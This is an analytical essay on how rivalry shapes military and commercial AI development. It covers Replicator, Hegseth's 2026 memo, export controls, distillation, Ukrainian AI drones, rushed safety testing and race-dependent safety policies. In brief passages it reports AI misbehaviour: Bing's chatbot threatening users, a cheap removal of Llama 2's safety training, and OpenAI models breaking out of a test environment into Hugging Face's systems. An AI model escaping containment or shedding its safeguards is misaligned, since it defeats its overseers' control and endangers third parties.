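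In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, an initiative to field "multiple thousands" of uncrewed systems on land, at sea and in the air within 18 to 24 months. The systems would be attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders could afford to lose them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), Hicks said Replicator would help overcome the Chinese military's advantage in "more ships, more missiles, more forces".

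Cheap drones could help in two ways. An enemy can cripple a fleet by sinking a few large ships, but it has to find and destroy a thousand drones one at a time. Shooting them down may also cost more than building them. At hypothetical prices of $50,000 for a drone and $1 million for the missile that stops it, an attack with 1,000 drones would cost $50 million to launch and $1 billion to defeat. The advantage disappears if the defender finds a cheaper way to stop drones, such as guns or jamming, or sends equally cheap drones of its own.

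That last possibility is a serious problem for Replicator. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that DJI, a Chinese company, had nearly cornered the world market for small commercial drones and many of their parts. In the 1970s, American planners competed in electronics, where the Soviet Union was weak. Through Replicator, the Pentagon tried to counter China's numerical advantage with drones, which China can make in even larger numbers, so the American advantage would have to come from software. The Pentagon hired seven companies to work on the drones' autonomy and command systems, but the Congressional Research Service notes that swarming, in which drones coordinate during an attack, would probably need further advances in AI or communications.

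Range is another difficulty. The Switchblade 600, one of the few Replicator weapons the Pentagon has named, flies about 40 kilometres, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The drone could be useful to troops already on Taiwan, but less so to American forces trying to reach the island.

From what is publicly known, Replicator missed its deadline by a wide margin. Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that troops had received hundreds of systems by the end of August 2025. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hicks and Sherman quote a former official who said that thousands more were on contract when he left that summer. They write that the programme was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025, but that they cannot say whether it met its goal. They helped design the programme, so they have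 an interest in judging it favourably. The Pentagon has since moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command.

Funding was late and small. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months into the financial year and never passed a regular one for 2025. Replicator was to cost about $1 billion over two years, less than 0.1 percent of American defence spending in that period. If the government had seen drones as its main hope of offsetting China's advantage in numbers, it would probably have spent more. Congress later provided at least $7.7 billion for this kind of weapon in a 2025 spending law, according to experts at the Council on Foreign Relations whom Hicks and Sherman cite.

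Chinese commentators called Replicator's original goal "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy". A year after the announcement, a state television channel broadcast a half-hour programme about the American "conspiracy". There is little public evidence that China changed its plans because of Replicator, and it may not have needed to, given its lead in manufacturing.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

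On 9 January 2026, Hicks's successors at the Pentagon adopted a broader strategy. In a memo for the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense is now also called, Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven projects, including one to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, and another for AI agents that help plan campaigns and carry out strikes.

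Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how reliably a system does what its developers or users intend. Still, this is an unusually direct statement of the trade-off between safety and speed by someone with the power to act on it.

Whether Hegseth is right depends on the task. If a chatbot makes a mistake in a draft supply order, a clerk can correct it, and waiting three months for a better model may do more harm than the mistakes. If a system proposes the wrong target for a missile, nobody can correct the error after the missile lands. Delay also does more harm in wartime than in peacetime. He applies one judgement to all these cases and tells officials to treat questions of risk "as if we were at war".

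He also wants the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. If a thorough test of a new model took ten weeks, the department would have to start about six weeks before the release, which requires the developer's cooperation, or cut the test short, or finish it after the model is in use. There is a reasonable argument for the rule, since newer models are often more reliable than the ones they replace, and a department that takes a year to approve each model will always be using an old one. But a model that is better on average can still have a new fault in the task that matters most.

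A third order creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" he wants to eliminate. Many military safety rules, including the directive on autonomous weapons, are the department's own policies rather than statutes, so the board could waive them. Whether it does will depend largely on who sits on it.

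Hegseth asked for regular measurements of how quickly the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects their missions. The public text does not ask for similar measurements of errors or accidents. Officials who compete for money on these measures will have a reason to deploy early and little reason to look for faults. Elise Annett, writing for the National Defense University, argues that the emphasis on speed in American military AI also draws attention away from multinational norms.

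Progress has been uneven. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, attracted over 1.7 million users in nine months, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. But OpenAI's ChatGPT joined the platform only at the end of August 2026, under an agreement signed in 2025. Its intended uses are planning, logistics and paperwork, where mistakes are usually easy to correct.

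Hegseth's demand for models without usage restrictions led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models American defence agencies had used since 2024. The memo required "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised such concerns and gave it three days to agree (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A Pentagon spokesman later said that the department wanted neither of these uses but would not let any company dictate its operational decisions (Common Dreams). A few hours after that, Anthropic's chief executive argued that frontier models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets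 without people (Dario Amodei, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, and the government declared it a supply chain risk and barred it from defence work. The California court ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses that the contract allowed (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The dispute shows that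 a supplier that insists on a safety condition can lose a customer who has other suppliers.

Hegseth's memo is a poor example of offsetting, because he never mentions China or names a weakness that AI should make up for. He writes that the United States must build on its existing lead, and lists its advantages in computing, models, capital and combat data. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions and still win. Hegseth claims a lead but calls for fewer precautions. That would make more sense if he thought the lead was small, but he doesn't estimate its size.

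### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers divide modern warfare into stages. Mechanised armies relied on engines and armour, and informatised ones on digital networks. In the next stage, which they call intelligentised warfare, AI takes over part of the fighting and decision-making. In its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, the Chinese government wrote that this kind of war was "on the horizon". It accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority through new technology, and admitted that China's forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. In October 2022, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up its development of uncrewed, intelligent weapons.

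A country that lags behind its rival has reason to welcome a new stage of military technology. If AI makes older equipment less important, that country can skip some of the decades its rival spent perfecting that equipment. The United States would then lose part of its existing advantage and would be the one responding. In its Replicator programme, by contrast, it was trying to offset China's advantage in numbers. Each government can truthfully describe its programme as an answer to the other's strength.

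China's army also lacks experience, having last fought a major war in 1979. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, collected complaints from official Chinese sources that some officers could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their troops or deal with surprises. Software that suggests plans, or plays the enemy in simulated battles, might help such officers. But an officer who cannot judge a situation will also struggle to tell when the software is wrong, so AI might hide this weakness in peacetime without removing it.

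Purchase records are better evidence of what China's army is doing than speeches are. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, found 343 AI contracts in Chinese military records from 2020. Many were for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, or guiding uncrewed vehicles. The total suggested annual spending of at least $1.6 billion, which is substantial but a small part of China's defence budget. In September 2025, the army paraded uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground robots through Beijing. The parade showed that China can build such machines, but not how well they would work against an enemy that jams their signals.

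The same kind of records show that China's military depends on American technology. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu could identify 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchases, nearly all of them designed by American companies such as Nvidia and Intel.

### How export controls slow China and spur it

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running together for weeks, so a developer with fewer or slower chips must train smaller models, take longer or find a more efficient method.

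AI developers in China say the chip export controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips.

The shortage also gave his engineers a reason to improve their methods. They trained their V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's weaker chips, which exchange data with each other more slowly than the versions sold elsewhere. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how they set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 percent, just to manage this traffic. Efficient methods stay useful after a shortage ends, and any developer who reads the report can copy them.

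Export controls also help Chinese chipmakers. Before 2022, Chinese companies that wanted the best chips bought them from Nvidia, so domestic makers had few customers to pay for improvements. Now many of those companies have to buy at home. The government added a third national chip fund in May 2024, worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. In 2025 its regulators told large Chinese companies to stop ordering some Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed them to buy, according to the Financial Times. The government was apparently willing to accept less computing power in the short term so that China would depend less on its rival.

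The Chinese company Huawei has used electricity to offset its weaker chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in April 2025 that each of Huawei's AI chips performed about a third as well as Nvidia's best, so Huawei connected 384 of them into one system, while Nvidia's comparable system had 72. The Huawei system had about 1.7 times as much total computing power but used about four times as much electricity. This trade-off can work for a country that can build power stations quickly, as long as it can make enough chips.

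China has difficulty making enough chips because the export controls also cover chipmaking machines. The most advanced chip factories use a type of lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and wastes more chips. A ban on chips alone would mainly create a market for Chinese substitutes, which the ban on machines makes harder to produce.

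The shortage affects companies immediately, while a new chip industry takes many years to build, so the controls will probably look more successful to someone who expects AI to become decisive within five years than to someone who expects it to take twenty. China wanted its own chips before the controls began. Its government was already aiming for much greater self-sufficiency in *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan published in 2015.

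### Learning from a rival's models

A developer that is short of chips can save some computing power through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer still needs chips for the training, but avoids much of the trial and error that went into finding good answers.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that the government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones.

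Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Developers everywhere do use it, often to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several causes of the developers' progress.

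Each side benefits from its own explanation of China's progress. If Chinese companies mainly copy, American officials can blame theft and need not doubt that the chip controls work, while the Chinese account, in which copying matters little, reflects well on Chinese engineers. DeepSeek's work on slow connections gives the Chinese account some support, since nobody can learn how to wire up thousands of chips by asking a chatbot questions. Blocking distillation would be a better test. If it is the main cause of China's progress, Chinese models should fall further behind within a few releases once American companies detect and block it.

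Distillation can also weaken the incentive to race, because in the model of Abraham and colleagues, a developer has less reason to hurry if whoever finishes second can easily get most of the benefit. But a leader that fears copying may keep its best models private, which would also prevent outsiders from testing them for dangers.

### Ukraine's AI-guided drones

Ukraine turned to drones to offset a shortage of artillery. "We have much less artillery than Russia, so we had to compensate with drones," said Serhii Skoryk of the Kyiv company Kvertus in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. One estimate cited by the magazine attributes 70 percent of the war's deaths and injuries to drones. Russia responded by jamming the radio links pilots use to steer drones and the satellite signals drones use to determine their location. Ukraine is using AI guidance to counter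 this jamming.

A drone that cannot receive satellite signals can navigate by matching the roads, rivers and terrain in its camera's view to stored satellite images, as the Ukrainian defence ministry explained in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Near the target, the drone's computer takes over the steering and follows the target in the live video. The drone then no longer needs its radio link, so jamming the link has no effect.

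CSIS, a think tank, gives the most widely quoted performance figures in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit uses about seven drones for every success at 15 percent, and fewer than two at 75 percent. Software can also recognise targets in combat from farther away, at an average of one kilometre, up from 300 metres, so the computer can take over earlier.

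The true improvement may be smaller. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official put the hit rate of manually controlled drones at 30 to 50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A rise from 40 to 75 percent nearly doubles the number of hits, whereas a rise from 15 to 75 percent multiplies it by five. The units that get new equipment first may also have the best pilots. CSIS adds that strikes are not very precise, and that Ukrainian forces often expect the drone to arrive within a "reasonable radius" of the target. That may be enough against a group of vehicles in a field, but it is much more dangerous in a town.

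Individual accounts are consistent with the figures. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who calls himself Mex described a strike from 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank, and said his unit could not have hit it without the extra guidance.

AI guidance eases the shortage of soldiers less directly. A new pilot needs less skill if the computer flies the hardest part, and a unit makes fewer flights if it needs two drones for a hit instead of seven. But most drones still need someone to launch them and choose a target. Swarms would ease the shortage more, because one person would direct many drones at once.

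Ukraine has adopted AI guidance quickly. In March 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that about 10,000 of the drones Ukraine had bought, or 0.5 percent, were AI-guided, and that an analyst believed the armed forces wanted to raise this share to half. If half of all drones became four times as likely to hit, the whole fleet would score two and a half times as many hits. By September 2026, Ukraine had used more than 10,000 drones of a single type, the Hornet, against targets inside Russia in three months, a defence source told Janes (2026). The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, and most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

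Russia has responded with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed. Ukraine has copied them, though the cable limits their range and can snag or break. Russia is also developing AI guidance. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that searches for targets by itself using a computer with an Nvidia chip. Chips that are small, cheap and common in civilian products are evidently hard to stop with export controls.

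Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded Ukraine's forces until 2024, has warned that his country has less than two years to master AI-powered drones before autonomous weapons make the battlefield "totally ruthless", according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. He may be wrong about the date, but jamming is a technical reason to expect less human control. Once jamming cuts the link to a drone, its pilot cannot call it back, even if a civilian car drives into view. As jamming becomes more effective, each side will want the computer to take over earlier in the flight, whether or not it prefers autonomous weapons.

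### Where weakness explains the pace

Ukraine is the clearest case of a state developing AI to offset a weakness. Its engineers would have had little reason to put AI on cheap drones if jamming had not disrupted the radio links. The improvements came soon after the jamming and addressed that specific problem, and units at the front could see within days whether a new version was better.

The motives for Replicator were more mixed. China's advantage in numbers explains why the Pentagon wanted large quantities of cheap drones for the Pacific. But Hicks and Sherman write that the main aim was to change how the Pentagon acquires weapons, and that Hicks's adviser at first called the plan a "Trojan Horse". Hicks's team decided to launch an urgent project before choosing drones as its focus. The team did believe that China's progress made reform urgent, so China was more than a pretext. But the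 two-year deadline had as much to do with the American budget cycle and the end of a presidential term as with any date on which China might attack.

In his memo, Hegseth uses the race mostly to justify changes to hiring, data sharing, contracts and office software, and a ban on "ideological tuning" of AI models. The ban has no obvious connection with how fast a rival is moving. Some of the changes may be sensible, but a department with three million employees would want better office software even if it had no rivals.

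China falls somewhere between Ukraine and the United States. The chip shortage has clearly affected how its companies build AI. They would probably not have worked so hard to get around slow connections between chips, or to build enormous clusters of weak ones, if they could have bought what they wanted. But China's wider ambitions predate the shortage. In 2017, five years before the export controls, its government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, with economic growth among its main aims.

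A race to offset a specific weakness may be easier to end than a race for dominance. If jamming stopped tomorrow, Ukraine would have much less need for drones that steer themselves, and the United States could buy fewer such drones if China stationed fewer missiles near Taiwan. A government that races for "dominance", the word Hegseth uses throughout his memo, has not named anything its rival could offer to get it to slow down.

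## How does rivalry change what AI firms build and how carefully they test it?

Firms also use AI to make up for a weakness elsewhere. In early 2023 Google handled more than 90 percent of the world's web searches, and Microsoft's Bing handled about 3 percent. On 7 February Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing. It ran on technology from OpenAI, whose chatbot, ChatGPT, had attracted a huge audience since November.

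### Microsoft's attack on Google search

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said "A race starts today," according to Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. He thought Microsoft, the weaker company in search, had less to lose than Google. Search was so profitable, he said, that Microsoft needed only "a few more users", while Google had to keep all its users and all its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters that month that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

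A hypothetical example shows why this favoured Microsoft. Suppose people make 100 searches, of which Google handles 90 and Microsoft 3, and each search earns a profit of 5 cents, or 4 cents with AI answers. If Microsoft adds AI answers and attracts 2 more searches, its profit rises from 15 to 20 cents. If Google adds them and keeps all its users, its profit falls from 450 to 360 cents. Google would do better not to add them unless it expected to lose more than 18 of its 90 searches without them.

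Microsoft's rival Google had built a similar chatbot by 2021 but kept it from the public, and in December 2022 its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had to be more cautious than a small startup because wrong answers would damage its reputation, CNBC reported. But Google was by then on a "code red" over ChatGPT, as Bove (2023) recalls in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*. On 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft's launch, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. Nadella called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", Business Today (2023) reported.

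Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have been reacting to the mistake or doubting that Google could keep up. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later. Davey Alba and Julia Love reported in Bloomberg that one employee who tested it had called it "a pathological liar", and that another had found that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. They also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible AI team, had overruled colleagues who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had corrected wrong assumptions in their assessment and added risks they had missed. Google released Bard as an experiment, separate from its search engine, which limited the harm from wrong answers.

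Microsoft was in a hurry too. Nico Grant and Karen Weise of The New York Times obtained an email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later. He expected the first company to introduce a product to win in the long run, and thought it might beat its rivals by only weeks. Within days of its launch, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for a reporter. In response, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. Schillace was right that the company could fix this problem later, but a chatbot in 2023 could do little except talk.

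Microsoft's challenge to Google gained it few customers. Bing had more than 100 million daily users by April 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Points to a ‘Generational Shift’ In Web Search Triggered By OpenAI*, but its share of searches was still only 3.4 percent at the end of the year. In October Nadella testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that he could hardly brush his teeth without encountering Google's power in search (Oreskovic 2023, *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*). Nadella had an interest in making Google look powerful, but Bing's small market share supports his claim. An attempt to offset a rival's advantage can therefore speed up the rival even if it does little for the company attempting it.

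### Why Meta gave its models away

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had a different weakness, because it reached most of its users through phones whose software Apple and Google controlled. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask people's permission before tracking them, and Meta expected this to cost it about $10 billion in advertising revenue the following year. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained his AI strategy in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), he wrote that building services under Apple's restrictions had been a formative experience. He did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way.

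Meta therefore published its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone could download and run them. Developers who could get a good model for free would have less reason to pay OpenAI or Google, and neither company would be able to dictate terms to Meta. Meta lost few sales by doing this because, as Zuckerberg wrote, "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Its licence for Llama 2, a 2023 model, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission first, which affected few companies besides the largest platforms.

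A company that keeps its weights private can correct a model or withdraw it. Meta could not do this with the copies of Llama that people had downloaded, and anyone with a copy could also undo its safety training. Gade, Lermen and colleagues, in *BadLlama* (2023), removed that training from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200. But outside researchers can examine an open model much more thoroughly than a private one, and several of the methods developers now use to look for faults came from such research. In 2023 and 2024 the danger was probably small, since the models added little to the harm people could already do with a search engine. Releasing the weights of a model that can break into computers would be more dangerous.

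Free weights, like distillation, narrow the gap between coming first and coming second, which gives everyone less reason to hurry. But they also help laggards keep up, which makes the leader less careful in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Zuckerberg later became more cautious about releasing them, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

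### OpenAI's code red

In December 2025 OpenAI was defending a lead. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many tests, and its Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that improving ChatGPT was now a "code red". He postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse.

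OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, about ten days later. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, said the code red had helped by concentrating resources but wasn't the reason for the release date. Her account is at least partly convincing, because a frontier model takes months to train, so the memo could have affected only the last stage of the work. However, developers also do many of their safety tests in that stage.

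The memo had a clearer effect on what OpenAI built. Altman moved people from other products to the one Google was threatening. This may have reduced risk for a while, since an agent that buys things for its user can do more damage than a chatbot that answers faster. A firm under pressure chooses the project that wins back customers, which isn't always the more dangerous one.

### Did competition shorten the tests?

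OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to present it before Google's event. Pranshu Verma and colleagues reported in The Washington Post that the safety team had to fit its tests into about a week, and that the company planned its launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. OpenAI said the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners. The Journal's sources said a later analysis found that the model exceeded the company's internal standard for persuasiveness. OpenAI's published report rated the model's persuasiveness as medium, which was within the limit for release.

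In April 2025, eight people who had worked on or knew about OpenAI's tests told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days to test models, instead of the months they once had. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said it took two months to find some of its dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI released o3, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, wrote that it had had relatively little time to test the model.

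OpenAI replied that it had automated many tests and could therefore finish them sooner. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Criddle's sources also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model instead of the one it released. The company said the versions were "basically identical".

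Both accounts can be true, because Criddle's sources described how many days some testers had, while OpenAI described how much it could do in a day. A computer can ask a model 10,000 questions about pathogens overnight, which would take a team of experts months. But automation does less to speed up tests that study people, such as a trial of whether novices make more progress in a laboratory with a model's help. Testers also need time to think of dangers nobody has listed. The shorter schedule was therefore probably less of a problem for familiar risks than for new ones.

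The comparison with GPT-4 has another weakness. OpenAI finished training that model in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT made chatbots a business, and spent much of the next six months adjusting the model's behavior as well as testing it. GPT-4 was also a large step beyond earlier models. The difference between six months for GPT-4 and one week for o3 would be strong evidence that OpenAI had become less careful if both models posed equally unfamiliar problems, but nobody outside the company can say how similar they were. GPT-4o is a better case because the sources name both the rival's event and the effect on the tests.

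### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its safety framework the day before it released o3. The revision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

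This reasoning underlies the shared cost that cancels out in the model of Abraham and colleagues. If criminals can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm but still annoy honest customers. The argument works for dangers from users who can easily switch to another model, but much less well for dangers that each system creates separately. If a developer has a 1 percent chance of losing control of its own model, another developer's carelessness does not reduce that chance.

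The last condition prevents OpenAI from fully copying a careless rival and stops two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other indefinitely. But the least careful developer can still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. Other companies have reserved a similar freedom. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that a single developer's precautions lose much of their social value if the rest of the industry doesn't adopt them.

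In February 2026 Anthropic went further. It dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were good enough, and replaced it with public safety goals, regular risk reports, and a conditional promise to delay. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic wrote in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also pointed out that there was no agreed way to tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that no company could meet some of Anthropic's highest security requirements without government help.

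Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old rule was meant to set off such an alarm.

Kaplan's argument depends on how much Anthropic's presence improves the race. Tan calls this kind of motive the saviour premium, and any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can appeal to it. The argument is strongest if a pause would be long enough for the company to lose its place at the frontier. A pause of a few weeks would set it back much less, and the old policy required Anthropic to stop only until it had better safeguards.

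Anthropic has promised to delay if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. This follows the logic of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which only a leader can be careful and still win. But in a close race, several companies can sincerely believe that somebody else is ahead, and then a promise like this would not require any of them to wait. Each company also has to judge who is ahead without knowing what its rivals have not yet released.

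### Evidence withheld because rivals might use it

Competition can reduce what the public learns about safety even when it doesn't affect the tests. In March 2025, for example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. Google explained that the first release had been experimental. Anthropic's dealings with METR involved a more important omission.

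Anthropic publishes reports on the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond people's ability to control it. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a small, vaguely worded staff survey. Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data for about 11 weeks and interview its researchers. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models.

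METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. On one index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. Employees with access to the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, which is so far above 1.9 that staff estimates of their own productivity seem a poor measure of a company's progress.

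Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder to check.

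The safety reason is serious, because a rival that learned exactly which use of AI had doubled Anthropic's speed could try the same thing within weeks. But the commercial reason would lead to the same redactions, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed. They also have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could still say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, which is a useful safeguard.

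The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public reports did not give a full picture. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That is consistent with the public statement, but readers would hardly have guessed that the company was so close to 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

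METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is hard to see in the models Anthropic has released, and becomes clear only when several models it has kept for internal use are included. Rivals have the same difficulty as the public, and if they have to guess how fast Anthropic is moving, they may guess too high.

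### When developers slowed down

In 2026 three of the largest developers delayed something for safety reasons, which a simple race model would not predict. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have crossed its "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. By then it had begun to restrict its research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, describes the measures. For two weeks OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

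OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This is one of the few public figures for the resources a frontier developer puts into safety. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the July incident took computing power worth another $4 million to $15 million. That is a tiny sum for a company that had just had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in one quarter, so the lost time probably mattered more. At least a week after the new safeguards began, OpenAI's head of alignment, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported.

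OpenAI also slowed down when it was behind Anthropic in revenue. It made $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic made more than $11.5 billion, and some OpenAI investors were disappointed, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Cabral argues that a company that is falling behind has a reason to gamble, but OpenAI chose not to.

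The pause is limited as evidence. Work on products for customers continued, and Altman said he still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Astra began a phased release on 3 September, about two weeks after the announcement, and that OpenAI presented it as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. Liu also quotes readers who suspected that a "safety pause" might become a convenient excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but outsiders would not be able to tell such an excuse from a real safety pause.

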